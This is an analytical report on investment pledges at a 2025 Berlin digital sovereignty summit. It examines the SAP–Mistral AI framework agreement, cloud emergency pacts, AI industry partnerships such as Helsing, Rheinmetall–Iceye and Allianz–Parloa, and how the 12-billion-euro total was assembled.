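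In November 2025 the governments wrote that the four partners "will formalize their commitment", which suggested that the commitment already existed and only had to be signed. A year later the German government described it more modestly, as an agreement to explore closer cooperation.

There is no agreed financing either, because the governments left that to the framework agreement. They never stated a budget, how the two countries would share the cost, or whether SAP and Mistral AI would contribute their own money. The partnership therefore adds nothing to the summit's verifiable investment.

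The delay became public in the autumn. Global Times' *德国退出示范项目，因为欧洲“AI独苗”靠不住？* (2026) summarises the German press reports. In late September *Der Spiegel* reported that the agreement was still outstanding. On 9 October *Die Welt* reported that the German government had confirmed its withdrawal from the project. A government spokesperson said there were currently no plans to buy from Mistral AI, and that the companies would develop the planned cooperation further on their own. *Die Welt* concluded that the framework agreement was on hold, while Gerke declared it off the table in the headline *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch*.

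The digital ministry denied any withdrawal and said that cooperation was continuing unchanged and that the government still backed European AI, according to heise online's *Digitalministerium stellt klar* (14 October 2026).

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest, because Germany had no contract to withdraw from. The ministry could keep talking to both companies and truthfully describe the talks as unchanged, even if it had no plans to buy anything from Mistral AI. The December answer confirms that the deadline passed without a contract, which is what matters for judging the announcement.

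*Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, has an interest in presenting European AI as a failure. Its article ends with a Chinese academic who praises the German decision as pragmatic. But its account of the missing agreement matches what the German government later told parliament.

The German government and Mistral AI gave no reasons, according to Global Times. SAP declined to comment on the negotiations and said only that its cooperation with Mistral AI had not changed. European media suggested two explanations.

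One possible explanation for the reported withdrawal is competition. The German AI developer Aleph Alpha had merged with the Canadian company Cohere, and the merged firm also offers sovereign AI to German authorities. In November, dpa's *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation* (2026) reported that the German state had later taken a symbolic one-euro stake in Cohere with special rights. This makes the explanation more plausible, since a government with a say in one supplier has less need for an agreement with its rival that looks exclusive. But it doesn't prove that Cohere was the reason, because the stake became public a month after the reports of a withdrawal and the planned partnership was open to other European suppliers.

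The other explanation is that Mistral's models were not good enough. Christian Kroll, who heads the Berlin search engine Ecosia, said the models available to his company were a year behind the competition. Ecosia had switched from OpenAI to Mistral only a few months earlier and was now moving to openly available models, including Chinese ones. Mistral's new model, Large 4, released in early October, did well on some tasks but was still behind the best American and Chinese models overall.

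Quality matters for agents that advise citizens or simulate budgets, but it is a less convincing reason to give up the whole project. Sorting invoices does not require the best model. Ecosia is also just one customer, and as a search engine it has more models to choose from than a ministry that will not send its files to an American provider.

Procurement law may have been another obstacle, although no one involved has said so. Under EU rules, public authorities normally have to put large contracts out to tender. A framework agreement that named two suppliers in advance would have needed either an exception or terms too loose to guarantee them any orders. By mid-2026 the German government had also found another way to buy AI for its offices, and SAP was one of the winners.

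### The German government's AI contract with Deutsche Telekom and SAP

In May 2026 the German digital ministry awarded a contract for a sovereign AI platform for public administration. Deutsche Telekom and SAP had come first in the tender, according to Langkamp's announcement for Telekom, *Telekom to Build Sovereign AI Platform for the German Federal Government*. Google and the German IT company adesso had lodged complaints about the award procedure but withdrew them.

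The platform will give federal, state and local authorities shared computing infrastructure for AI. Its first uses include processing documents, managing knowledge and summarising texts. It should also speed up planning and approval procedures. ERP Today's *SAP and Deutsche Telekom Put Sovereign AI at the Center* also mentions an AI assistant called KIPITZ. Several of these tasks resemble those of the agents for officials that France and Germany had described in Berlin. Germany is therefore going ahead with part of the work planned for the four-party partnership under a contract that Mistral AI did not win and that does not involve France.

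Accounts of the contract's value differ. Converge Digest's *Deutsche Telekom and SAP to Build Sovereign AI for Germany* reports that the ministry booked 250 million euros' worth of capacity in German data centres. *KI-Cloud und GovTech* (Cornelißen, 2026), which examines the EU procurement notices and a government answer to parliament, gives the value as up to 250 million euros. The second account is more reliable because it comes from the procurement records. Actual orders could therefore be much lower than 250 million.

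The contract is also easy to confuse with GovTech Deutschland's framework contract for cloud services. Both are worth up to 250 million euros, and the digital ministry joined GovTech Deutschland, an association, as a full member in January 2026. Cornelißen found that the two contracts have different buyers and different winners.

Neither contract should be counted in the summit's investment total, because the state is paying the companies. The AI platform is still an example of a binding commitment, with a tender, a winner, a period for complaints and a maximum value, none of which the four-party partnership had.

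SAP and Telekom have also worked together on a smaller project for the German government, a prototype of an AI-based "citizens' app" or "Germany app". In April 2026, Moritz Heuberger, a member of parliament, asked the digital ministry in writing about the prototype's cost. In his question, reproduced in the ministry's reply by Jarzombek (2026), he described SAP and Telekom as the developers. The prototype does not commit the government to buying the finished product.

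Without the framework agreement, either government can still buy from SAP or Mistral AI separately. But at least for now, the two countries lack the shared requirements that would have let the companies develop a product once and sell it to both. If each state writes its own specifications, the companies will have to adapt their products twice, and smaller member states will have no common model to copy.

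### Delos Cloud and Bleu

Delos Cloud and Bleu were the only partners in this group to sign an agreement specific to the two of them at the summit. SAP founded Delos Cloud to serve the German state. Bleu, a joint venture between Capgemini and the telecoms group Orange, does similar work in France. Both offer Microsoft services from data centres under local control. Delos Cloud promised to help Bleu in a crisis, but had not yet begun its own regular service, which was due to start in 2026, according to Tech Europe.

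The two companies made a "mutual assistance commitment" for severe emergencies, including cyberattacks and war. SAP said they would cooperate across the border to detect incidents early, analyse them, fend off attacks and repair the damage. Martin Merz, who heads SAP's sovereign cloud services business, said the aim was to protect both countries' national security interests.

The companies intended to work out the exact form of their cooperation only after signing. When Handelsblatt asked, SAP named two possibilities: the companies could set up a joint situation centre to exchange information, and they could store backup copies of each other's data.

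A situation centre would be the easier of the two. Bleu and Delos Cloud run similar services, so if attackers break into one company's systems through a weakness, the other can look for the same weakness within hours. Their engineers could also understand each other's systems quickly. The companies would need secure communication, staff with the right security clearance, and rules on what each may tell the other about its government customers.

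Backup copies would provide more protection. A copy in France would save a German ministry's files if a fire or missile destroyed the German data centres. To keep the ministry working, Bleu would also need spare servers with compatible software, a network connection that still functioned, and a way for German officials to log in. Somebody would have to pay for this capacity while it was unused, and the German authorities would have to allow sensitive data to leave the country. Encryption could make that easier if the keys stayed in Germany, but there would also have to be an emergency plan for the keys.

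For the commitment to be worth much in practice, the partners would also have to define what counts as an emergency and who can declare one. They would have to decide what happens if both are under attack at the same time, when neither can easily spare staff or servers. This could well happen, because a weakness in the Microsoft software they share would affect both. A joint exercise would be good evidence of progress, since it would show whether French engineers can restore a German service.

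### SAP and Capgemini

SAP and Capgemini were already partners when SAP announced in Berlin that the two would sign a cooperation agreement and launch a "Sovereign Technology Partnership". The announcement is in the future tense, so it does not by itself prove that they signed anything that day.

The partnership is to offer European organisations help managing and moving their data, along with cloud infrastructure, automation and AI agents. Cybersecurity is another stated aim. The offer is open to European industry generally, including public bodies and companies in regulated sectors.

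The division of labour is fairly clear even without the contract. SAP develops the software, while consultancies such as Capgemini install it, transfer the old data and adapt the system to the customer. An authority that wants to move its accounts to a sovereign cloud needs both the software and these services, and the services often take longer. The partnership could therefore remove a practical obstacle to such moves if it produced trained teams and tested methods.

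But SAP's partnership with Capgemini could just as well be a new name for work the two companies already did together. SAP named no customer, product, start date or number of staff, so outsiders have no baseline for measuring growth. Capgemini is also one of Bleu's two owners, so SAP's three French partnerships are less separate than they appear. If a French ministry bought SAP software through Bleu and hired Capgemini to install it, the companies could count the same contract as a success for both partnerships.

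## The eighteen AI partnerships and Nextcloud's investment plan

SAP's cooperation with Mistral AI was also one of eighteen partnerships that the EU AI Champions Initiative presented at the Berlin summit. The initiative put their combined investment at one billion euros, as AFP reported in its SpaceDaily story. Neither the initiative's website nor the press coverage of the summit contains a full list. The seven partnerships that can be identified each involve at least one German company, and none came with an investment figure of its own.

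### The initiative and its one billion euros

The initiative brings together large companies that might buy AI and young companies that want to sell it. Nordic Life Science's *60+ European companies launch the ‘EU AI Champions Initiative’* lists Mercedes-Benz, Lufthansa and Deutsche Telekom among the founders, alongside Mistral AI, Helsing, Parloa and Black Forest Labs. By July 2026 the initiative had more than 110 supporting organisations, according to its website. Some of the Berlin partnerships are therefore between two of its members.

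General Catalyst, which leads the initiative, is a venture capital firm. Such firms make money when the startups they invest in grow, and contracts with carmakers or insurers help startups grow. The deals may still be good, but General Catalyst has a commercial reason to describe them favorably.

It also lobbies. At the launch, its members called for a major simplification of EU rules, according to Agence Europe's *60 major companies join forces to help European AI take off*. In a later open letter, company heads asked the European Commission to delay important parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, by two years. The signatories included the heads of Mercedes-Benz, Mistral AI, Black Forest Labs, Parloa and Spread AI, all of which had deals to present in Berlin. At the summit, France and Germany supported a twelve-month delay to the rules on high-risk systems, according to *Key Takeaways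 from the European Digital Sovereignty Summit 2025 in Berlin* (2025) by Wire, a messaging app company whose chief executive attended.

The initiative's first figure, given in Paris, was 150 billion euros over five years, much more than one billion. Accounts differ on who was to provide the money. Tech Monitor described it as a commitment by more than 20 international investors, including Blackstone and KKR, while Euronews (2025) attributed the plan to 20 corporations, firms and start-ups. An investment fund would use its share to buy stakes in companies, but a corporation might spend it on its own computers and staff.

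By November 2025 the initiative said it had mobilised around 20 billion euros for European AI companies and projects, according to Tech Europe. An even pace towards 150 billion would have required 22.5 billion in those nine months, so the initiative looks nearly on schedule. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell how much of the money investors would have put into European AI anyway. Tech.eu's *AI funding in H2 2025* reports that Mistral AI alone raised 1.7 billion euros in September 2025, and a fast-growing company could probably have found investors without an alliance.

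The one billion euros for the Berlin partnerships has the same weakness. It averages about 56 million euros per partnership, which is plausible for a factory or a large development programme but high for a contract to use image software. The initiative may have counted customers' payments, the partners' own development costs or new capital for the start-ups. If an insurer subscribes to a software service, the insurer will normally record a running cost and the supplier will record revenue, but neither has necessarily invested anything. Tech Europe wrote that the projects were "intended to bundle" the sum, so at least part of the spending still lay ahead, and it had no stated end date.

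### The seven partnerships with known members

AFP named SAP and Mistral AI and mentioned deals involving Siemens, Mercedes-Benz and Allianz. Tech Europe described the Mercedes-Benz and Allianz deals and added three in defence and space. It mentioned the initiative when introducing its list but did not specify which deals were part of the package. The three defence and space deals probably were, because Helsing and Mistral AI were founding members and the head of Spread AI signed the open letter. Iceye is the least certain case because it was neither a founder nor a signatory.

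| Partners | Countries | Purpose | Kind of deal | Known result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP, Mistral AI | Germany, France | language models in business software | extension | chatbot in use at Swiss Federal Railways, begun separately |
| Helsing, Mistral AI | Germany, France | AI models for the military | extension | no joint product reported |
| Rheinmetall, Iceye | Germany, Finland | radar satellites | joint venture, announced before the summit | contract worth 1.7 billion euros, satellites in use |
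| Rheinmetall, MBDA, Spread AI | Germany and several others | faster development and approval of weapons | existing customers, new joint work | nothing further reported |
| Black Forest Labs, Mercedes-Benz | Germany | image generation | customer contract | nothing further reported |
| Allianz, Parloa | Germany | customer service | apparently a new customer contract | nothing further reported |
| Siemens, partner unknown | Germany and unknown | unknown | unknown | nothing further reported |

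Only two of the seven are clearly Franco-German, and both involve Mistral AI. MBDA's deal with Spread AI could be a third, since MBDA, a missile manufacturer owned by Airbus, BAE Systems and Leonardo, has sites in France, Germany, Britain and Italy. Two are purely German and none is purely French, although French companies may be better represented among the other eleven.

Some of those may have been in fields that the seven barely cover. Wire mentioned a "broader list of Franco-German industrial collaborations" in cybersecurity, defence, deep tech and AI. The commitment between Delos Cloud and Bleu fits that description, and Tech Europe put it first on its own list. It may therefore be one of the eighteen, though neither the initiative nor SAP described it that way.

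The Siemens deal can't be assessed because AFP reported neither the partner nor the purpose. Siemens also takes part in the Munich data centre, but nothing connects that project to the initiative's package.

AFP described all eighteen partnerships as new. Among the six with known content, that is fully true at most of Allianz and Parloa.

### Helsing and Mistral AI

The Munich company Helsing makes strike drones that Ukraine has used and electronic warfare software for the Eurofighter. It had been working with Mistral AI for nine months before the Berlin summit. Helsing (2025) announced the partnership in Paris on 10 February 2025, during the AI summit where the initiative began.

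The first agreement concentrated on vision-language-action models. An ordinary language model takes in and produces text, while a vision-language-action model also takes in camera images and can output commands to a machine. For example, an operator could tell a drone in plain words to search the edge of a forest for vehicles. The model would have to interpret the instruction, steer the drone, recognise a vehicle in the images and report back in words the operator can check. Helsing wanted to help weapons systems understand their surroundings and help operators decide faster.

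In Berlin the two companies extended the work to models for operational use in situational awareness, target recognition and the analysis of complex sensor data. These uses are closer to the battlefield than the research described in February, so the models must be more reliable. In a war, a model that mistakes a tractor for a tank can get a farmer killed, so an army would want to know how often this happens in fog, at night or when the enemy uses decoys. The companies published no test results, budget or delivery date with the announcement.

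There is little sign of the extension since then. Mistral AI's customer page *Helsing develops next-generation AI systems for European defense* (24 April 2026) describes the partnership as the one announced in Paris. Its wording closely follows the original press release, including the focus on vision-language-action models. Military customers often insist on secrecy, so a lack of public information is weaker evidence of inactivity here than it would be for a chatbot.

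*Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the German government was preparing a 580-million-euro contract for Helsing to build a "combat cloud", software through which aircraft exchange data. Germany wanted to save this part of FCAS, its fighter aircraft project with France and Spain, after the effort to build the fighter itself had failed.

The software is at the centre of CFSN, a German project for uncrewed combat aircraft. By early November, Helsing had given the Bundeswehr's procurement office the source code for the first release, according to Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026). The German state owns the software, and its engineers can read the source code and, if they have the skills, change it without waiting for Helsing.

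On 11 November 2026 Helsing introduced another product, Clarity, which organises battlefield information for operators to review. EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* reports the company's statement that customers control the platform's data and operations. It also reports that the German armed forces aim to start introducing AI-enabled systems in 2027.

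Clarity does roughly what Helsing and Mistral AI described in Berlin as situational awareness, so it could contain some of their joint work. But both Clarity and the combat cloud are Helsing products, and Helsing was developing military software before it began working with Mistral AI. They would count as results of the partnership only if one of the companies confirmed that they use Mistral's models. The 580 million euros is public money, not company investment.

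### Rheinmetall and Iceye

The satellite project has produced more than any other deal in the group. The Finnish company Iceye operates a fleet of radar satellites. Rheinmetall, until recently known mainly for artillery, tanks and ammunition, contributes its contacts with armies and a site in Neuss, near Düsseldorf.

The satellites use synthetic aperture radar (SAR). Each one sends radio pulses to the ground and records the echoes. Because the pulses pass through cloud and don't depend on sunlight, the method works at night and in bad weather. A small antenna would normally produce a blurred picture from orbit, so a computer combines the echoes from many points along the satellite's path, as if they had reached one very long antenna. For an army, this means troops can't hide their movements by waiting for clouds.

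Rheinmetall and ICEYE announced their planned joint venture in May 2025 and formally established it in November, according to European Security & Defence (2025). They presented the new company, Rheinmetall ICEYE Space Solutions, on 7 November, as European Spaceflight's *ICEYE and Rheinmetall Win €1.7 Billion German Armed Forces Contract* reports, so it was eleven days old when it appeared in news from the Berlin summit. In June 2026, *ICEYE, Rheinmetall form German joint venture for space-based ISR* (Hitchens and Martin, 2026) again presented the company as newly formed and reported that four German space start-ups would be its initial partners. Anyone counting announcements from press reports could easily count this project three or four times.

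On 18 December 2025, a month after the summit, the companies announced that the Bundeswehr had ordered radar images for about 1.7 billion euros gross. The contract runs to the end of 2030 and can be extended. It averages 340 million euros a year over five years. "Gross" in German contracts usually means that the price includes value added tax, which at 19 percent would leave the companies about 1.43 billion euros.

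The Bundeswehr calls the project SPOCK 1 and is buying it as a service. The joint venture runs the satellites and ground stations, evaluates the images with AI and delivers a large number of them every day. The Bundeswehr has exclusive use of some of the satellites. Ordinary customers for commercial images share satellites and may have to wait while a satellite photographs somewhere else.

It became public on 6 October 2026 that the Bundeswehr can now direct SPOCK 1 satellites itself (Linnemann, *SPOCK 1*, 2026). The joint venture reached this point less than a year after the order (hartpunkt, *Rheinmetall ICEYE Space Solutions stellt Bundeswehr mit SPOCK 1 Zugriff auf SAR-Satelliten*, 2026). Rheinmetall also announced that day that series production had begun in Neuss. ntv's *Rheinmetall stellt Satelliten her* (2026) and trend.at's *Rheinmetall startet Serienproduktion von Satelliten* (2026)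 both linked the start of production to the Bundeswehr's exclusive access.

The factory is to make about 50 satellites a year. The first one from Neuss should reach orbit in early 2027, on a rocket from the American company SpaceX. Germany is already receiving the images it ordered, but the satellites the Bundeswehr uses now must come from somewhere else, presumably Iceye's existing production.

Production started roughly on time. In December 2025 Iceye had planned to start in the third quarter of 2026, and the announcement came six days into the fourth. Fifty satellites a year matches the rate of one a week that Iceye had mentioned around the Berlin summit. It isn't clear whether that weekly rate was for the Neuss factory or for all Iceye's sites, so the match may be a coincidence.

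The project is therefore the best example of a promise kept, though the summit had little to do with it. The partners had agreed on the joint venture six months earlier, and the customer was the German state. Rheinmetall and Iceye have presumably spent a good deal on the factory, but they have not said how much. The Bundeswehr contract can't be part of the initiative's one billion euros, since it is larger than that and the partners announced it a month later.

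### Rheinmetall, MBDA and Spread AI

Rheinmetall's second partnership is with Spread AI, a Berlin start-up. Companies in the defence industry complain of slow approvals and of information scattered among many organisations. Spread AI wants to connect this information through digital twins, which are virtual copies of machines and production processes.

If a sensor supplier goes out of business and Rheinmetall has to fit a different sensor to a vehicle, its engineers must find out which cables, programs and safety tests depend on the old one. If that information is spread across drawings, spreadsheets and test reports kept by different departments, the search can take weeks, and the authority that approves the vehicle may have to repeat part of it. A digital twin links the sensor to everything that depends on it, so the engineers can immediately see which tests they have to repeat, and an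 inspector can check whether they repeated them.

Rheinmetall and MBDA were already Spread AI customers. Rheinmetall uses the technology to keep more of its systems ready for operation, and MBDA uses it to automate parts of its quality inspection. In Berlin, the companies added the aim of a common basis for development, with continuous data from design to production. Robert Göbel, Spread AI's chief executive, hoped for "clear decisions, fewer delays and better coordination" between authorities, contractors and users.

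The partnership does not include the authorities. Rheinmetall and MBDA can prepare their documents faster, but they cannot make a procurement office hire more inspectors or accept a digital twin in place of a paper file. If an approval takes eighteen months and the file is with the authority for twelve of them, software at the companies can save at most six. Secrecy is another obstacle, because both companies work on classified projects and each would need to be sure that the other saw only what it was allowed to see.

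No one has publicly reported progress on the joint work. The companies could show progress by publishing the time from design to approval for one weapon system before and after the joint work. None of the three announced a target for that time.

### Black Forest Labs and Mercedes-Benz

Black Forest Labs, from Freiburg, develops AI models that generate and edit images. Such models usually start with random noise and turn it, step by step, into a picture that matches a written description. Users can also supply their own pictures. Robin Rombach, the company's chief executive, said an upcoming model could place two characters in a new scene or change their clothes and surroundings, and that it would also design website layouts.

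A carmaker can use this to photograph a new model once and then show it on a mountain road for Swiss customers and in city traffic for Japanese ones, without sending a car and a film crew to either place. Designers can try out ideas before anyone builds a physical model. The difficulty is accuracy, since a generated advertisement with the wrong headlights would misrepresent the car Mercedes sells.

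In a modest announcement on the fringes of the summit, the start-up Black Forest Labs said that Mercedes-Benz was using its technology for marketing and design. That makes Mercedes-Benz a customer, like Deutsche Telekom, Adobe, Samsung and Meta. The companies gave no contract value, and the announcement's present tense suggests that the work had begun before 18 November. Choosing good image software is an everyday purchase for a carmaker, although Katrin Lehmann of Mercedes-Benz said that Europe needed "greater technological self-confidence". The deal may still help Black Forest Labs win other customers, because Mercedes-Benz is well known.

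A few weeks later, in December 2025, Black Forest Labs raised 258 million euros from investors, separately from its Mercedes contract. By Tech.eu's count, that was almost half of the 544 million euros that German AI companies raised in the second half of the year. Deals this large normally take more than a month to negotiate, so the initiative could have counted the money in advance. It would then make up a quarter of the one billion euros, but there is no evidence that the initiative included it.

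### Allianz and Parloa

Allianz wants AI agents from Parloa, a Berlin start-up, to answer standard enquiries, take down insurance claims and handle routine conversations. If someone calls about a burst pipe, an agent can check who is calling, ask when the damage happened, open a claim and pass the case to an employee if the answers are unclear. Older chatbots follow a script and fail when a customer says something unexpected. Sirma Boshnakova of Allianz promised customers "hyper-personalised support around the clock".

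Allianz had started using AI years before its partnership with Parloa. It was already using 90 AI bots from Cognigy, one of Parloa's competitors, and had reportedly just extended that contract. Tech Europe could not find out what the new partnership meant for Cognigy.

The announcement is compatible with very different outcomes. Parloa's agents could take over the work of the 90 bots, so that Allianz would change supplier without using much more AI. They could instead handle claims that employees had dealt with until then, which would expand Allianz's use of AI. Allianz might also run both systems side by side for a year and keep the better one, or let its national subsidiaries choose. The extension of the Cognigy contract makes a quick replacement unlikely but doesn't indicate which of the other outcomes to expect.

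The number of bots is also an unreliable measure of AI use, because one bot may only tell callers the opening hours while another handles every car insurance claim in a country. If Allianz replaced ten small bots with one capable agent, the number would fall while its use of AI increased. It would be more useful to know how many conversations the agents complete without human help and, since a completed conversation may not solve the customer's problem, how many of those customers call again about the same one.

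It is just as unclear how much of the money is new spending. Suppose Allianz paid Cognigy five million euros a year and now pays the same amount to Parloa. The initiative could truthfully report a five-million-euro contract for a European AI company, although Allianz's total spending on AI would not have changed. An outsider would need both contracts to calculate the additional amount, and companies rarely publish even one.

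Neither Allianz nor Parloa is known to have published such figures by late 2026. The questions of what the customer used before and whether it stopped using it also apply to other purchases in the package. They were easier to ask about Allianz only because Handelsblatt, which wrote the Tech Europe article, knew about the earlier supplier.

### Nextcloud's 250 million euros

Nextcloud's investment plan, unlike the partnerships, has a definite sum attached. The German company makes open-source software for file sharing, document editing, email, chat and video calls. Organisations can run it on their own servers, which makes it an alternative to Microsoft's office services for authorities that don't want to store their data with an American provider.

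Nextcloud plans to invest more than 250 million euros by 2030. It announced the programme on 5 November 2025, thirteen days before the summit, according to *Sovereignty 2030* (Weissthaner, 2025). The money is meant for product development, including AI functions, and for partner companies, public education and the volunteers who contribute to the software. Nextcloud intends to spend more of it on "brain power and genuine collaboration" than on infrastructure, and wants to hire hundreds of developers. The company is profitable and owned by its employees, and it will not take venture capital or other outside funding, so the investment has to come from what customers pay.

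The plan almost certainly does not belong to the initiative's package. Nextcloud did not mention the EU AI Champions Initiative in its announcement, and it was neither a founder of the initiative nor a signatory of its open letter. That alone proves little, since Allianz was also missing from both lists and still took part in one of the eighteen partnerships. But the initiative presented partnerships, and Nextcloud's plan is a single company's budget with no partner. Nextcloud did mention another alliance, the EuroStack Foundation, which it had helped to found in October. The 250 million euros should therefore be treated as separate from the one billion.

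It is harder to say how much of the 250 million is additional spending. Over five years, it comes to 50 million a year. Frank Karlitschek, Nextcloud's chief executive, said that the company had increased its research and development spending to "tens of millions per year". If that means 20 million, continuing at the same level would cost 100 million over five years, and 150 million would be extra. If it means 40 million, only 50 million would be extra. The comparison also somewhat overstates the increase, because the new programme includes education and support for partners as well as research and development.

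Nextcloud was already growing quickly, with bookings (the value of new contracts) rising by 50 to 70 percent a year. If it spent 20 million euros on development in 2025 and increased this by only 32 percent a year, its total spending would reach 250 million by 2030. Nextcloud could therefore meet the pledge without changing its plans if it kept growing at its previous rate. But if growth slowed sharply, the pledge would become a burden, because the company has no outside investors to cover the shortfall.

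Nextcloud's hiring target is more demanding. The company wants seven times as many employees within five years, which requires growth of about 48 percent a year. If development spending rose at the same rate from 20 million euros, it would total about 370 million over the five years. So Nextcloud would have to do most of its hiring towards the end, start from a lower level of spending or invest considerably more than it promised. The number of employees is also easier to check than the investment, although the announcement did not include the current number.

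Nextcloud scheduled a new version of its software, Hub 26 Spring, for 9 June 2026, to coincide with a conference in Munich. The company was already releasing new versions before it announced its investment programme, so the launch is poor evidence of extra spending. To show that spending has risen, Nextcloud would have to publish its development costs for 2025 and 2026, or at least the number of developers it has hired.

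## What the total of 12 billion euros is made of

The sums companies published in November 2025 add up almost exactly to Merz's total. The Schwarz Group's data centre in Lübbenau accounts for 11 billion euros and the eighteen AI partnerships for about 1 billion. No official breakdown has confirmed this reconstruction. If it is right, one German project makes up about nine tenths of what companies pledged at the summit.

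### How the governments worded the figure

According to the Federal Chancellery, Merz thanked companies for pledging during the summit to invest the money "in Europe as a digital business location". Another version of AFP's report attributed the pledges to "European companies", while Digital Watch wrote of European tech companies and "key digital technologies". The Jacques Delors Centre, a research institute in Berlin, wrote more cautiously of "promised private investment". AFP converted the total to 13.9 billion dollars, but one copy of its report printed that figure as euros.

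The differences affect which projects belong in the total. "During the summit" probably also covers the days around it. A strict reading would exclude Lübbenau, because Schwarz Digits announced the project's cost the day before. Other companies would then have had to pledge some 11 billion euros in Berlin without anyone reporting it.

AFP noted at the time that Merz gave no details, and the governments did not provide them in their later texts. The digital ministry's summit page links to the programme, a speech, photographs and a press release from the day before, but has no list of pledges. On 2 December 2025 France and Germany informed the other member states about the results. Their note to the EU Council covers regulation, sensitive data, cloud security and advanced AI, but contains no investment sum. The note is only two pages long, so the omission may mean little, although there was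 room for a confirmed total.

### Adding up the known sums

| Announcement | Sum in euros | Date of the sum | Part of the 12 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz Group, Lübbenau | 11 billion | 17 November 2025 | almost certainly |
| Eighteen AI partnerships | 1 billion | 18 November 2025 | probably |
| Nextcloud | over 250 million | 5 November 2025 | possibly |
| Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia, Munich | 1 billion | 4 November 2025 | possibly, in place of the partnerships |

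Lübbenau (11 billion euros) and the partnerships (1 billion) add up to 12 billion euros. Counting Nextcloud's programme separately would bring the total to 12.25 billion, which fits Merz's "more than 12 billion" slightly better. This is weak evidence that the government included Nextcloud, because if the other two figures are each rounded to the nearest billion, their true sum could be anywhere between 11 and 13 billion.

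The case for including Lübbenau is much stronger. Without it, the other three items in the table add up to only 2.25 billion euros, nearly 10 billion short of the total. The digital minister also attended the ground-breaking and linked it to the week of the summit, so the government clearly regarded the project as belonging with the summit announcements.

The source of the remaining billion is less certain. The Munich data centre cost 1 billion euros, and the initiative put the same value on its eighteen partnerships, so adding either to the 11 billion gives 12 billion. The government probably didn't count both, because Merz was promoting investment and could then have announced 13 billion. The partnerships are the more likely source because the initiative presented them and their total value at the summit.

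Lübbenau's share hardly depends on these choices. It is 92 percent of 12 billion and 90 percent of 12.25 billion.

### The French companies' share

Schwarz and Nextcloud are German, so by this breakdown French companies can have contributed only to the 1 billion euros for the eighteen partnerships. Their share of the total is therefore at most about 8 percent, and would be that high only if they paid for all the partnerships.

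The estimate narrows if the partnerships are equally large, at about 56 million euros each, and the partners in each one share the cost equally. Mistral AI is the only French company in the partnerships with known members, apart from the multinational MBDA. Its half of the cost of two partnerships would be 56 million euros, or roughly 0.5 percent of the 12 billion. If all eleven unknown partnerships were entirely French, the French share would rise to between 5 and 6 percent.

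The true figure probably lies in the lower half of that range, since every partnership with known members includes a German company. It could be close to zero, because Mistral AI sells models, and if Helsing or SAP pays for them, the French company receives money instead of investing it.

France and Germany hosted the summit together, but French companies account for little of the 12 billion euros. The total doesn't show how much they invested in digital technology in 2025, because they may have announced their plans elsewhere or come to Berlin with partnerships that had no stated value.

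### How such totals mislead

The pledges do not all cover the same period. Nextcloud's programme runs until 2030, Schwarz has given a completion date for only half of the Lübbenau site, and the partnerships have no stated end. Merz's total would be the same whether Schwarz spent its 11 billion euros over five years or ten, but the effect on computing capacity in 2030 would be very different.

The largest problem with the 12 billion euro total is that most of it came from earlier plans. Schwarz had settled the site and size of its Lübbenau project by December 2024, and companies had made all but 1 billion euros of the total public before 18 November. That 1 billion was for the partnerships, several of which extended existing work, so at most about a twelfth of the total was new on the day.

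Some of the remaining billion may not be investment in the usual sense. For example, Allianz pays Parloa to answer telephone calls, which is normally a running cost, like electricity or rent.

Double counting is the hardest error to detect from outside. If an insurer pays a start-up five million euros and the start-up spends it on developers, each company can truthfully report five million, and a list that adds their reports will show ten. The same investment can also be counted at two summits. In October 2026 Merz mentioned investment by the Schwarz Group again, at a conference whose total included past projects, according to *Companies agree to invest 230 billion euros in Germany* (2026). He may have meant the newer data centre planned for Dummerstorf, but if that total also includes Lübbenau, anyone who adds the two summits' totals counts 11 billion euros twice.

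### "Made for Germany"

Merz had welcomed a far larger investment pledge four months before the Berlin summit. On 21 July 2025, 61 companies and investors presented the "Made for Germany" initiative at the Chancellery, pledging to invest 631 billion euros by 2028. Siemens and Deutsche Bank were among the founders. According to Cyprus Mail's *German giants pledge €631bn to revive economy and investor trust* (2025), the sum included capital investment, research spending and commitments from international investors.

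The "Made for Germany" total of over 630 billion euros also mixed old and new plans. The news agency dpa reported this on the first day, in *“Made for Germany” initiative planning large investments* (2025), but the size of each part remained unclear. GMT8 Press' *Germany announced a investment plan of over 630 billion euros* (2025) put the additional investment at over 100 billion euros, which would be about 16 percent of the total. This figure may be unreliable, because GMT8 Press is a news aggregator and the German government could not provide a split of its own.

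Members of parliament from the opposition party AfD asked the government whether it had checked the 631 billion. In the Bundestag's *Nachfragen zur Unterstützung der Initiative „Made for Germany“* (2025), the government answered that it was not part of the initiative and knew only the published total, which the initiative had calculated by adding up its members' reports. The consultancy McKinsey collected those reports, according to press research that the questioners cited. So the government celebrated the number without knowing how much of it would replace worn-out equipment and how much would add something new. The 12 billion may have been calculated in a similar way, but the method is unknown.

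Unlike the Berlin total, "Made for Germany" has the advantage of progress reports. By October 2026 the initiative had 147 members, had promised to invest over 850 billion euros by 2028 and said that more than 200 billion had been invested in 2025, according to *“Made for Germany” initiative to invest 850 billion euros* (2026).

How ambitious the pledge is depends on whether the 850 billion includes 2025. If it does, about 650 billion remains for the next three years, or 217 billion a year. That is at most 8 percent more than in 2025, and inflation would take away part of the increase, so the members would have promised to carry on much as before. If the 850 billion starts in 2026, they would have to invest about 283 billion a year, roughly 40 percent more than in 2025. The first reading is more likely because the initiative presented the 2025 spending as a result of its work, even though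 the companies did not appear at the Chancellery until late July of that year.

### Whether a public total has an effect of its own

Associations of medium-sized companies called the July meeting a publicity stunt. A government spokesman rejected this and described the meeting as a joint effort by government and industry to show that investing in Germany was possible and worthwhile. Merz spoke of "one of the largest investment initiatives we've seen in decades", as quoted in GTAI's *More than EUR 600 Billion in Private Investments Coming in Germany*.

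There is a reasonable argument for this. A chief executive who has announced a figure beside the chancellor will find it embarrassing to cancel the project. A company that is unsure about Germany may also become more confident when it sees competitors and suppliers investing there. On this view, it doesn't matter much that some of the plans are old, because publicity makes old plans less likely to fail too.

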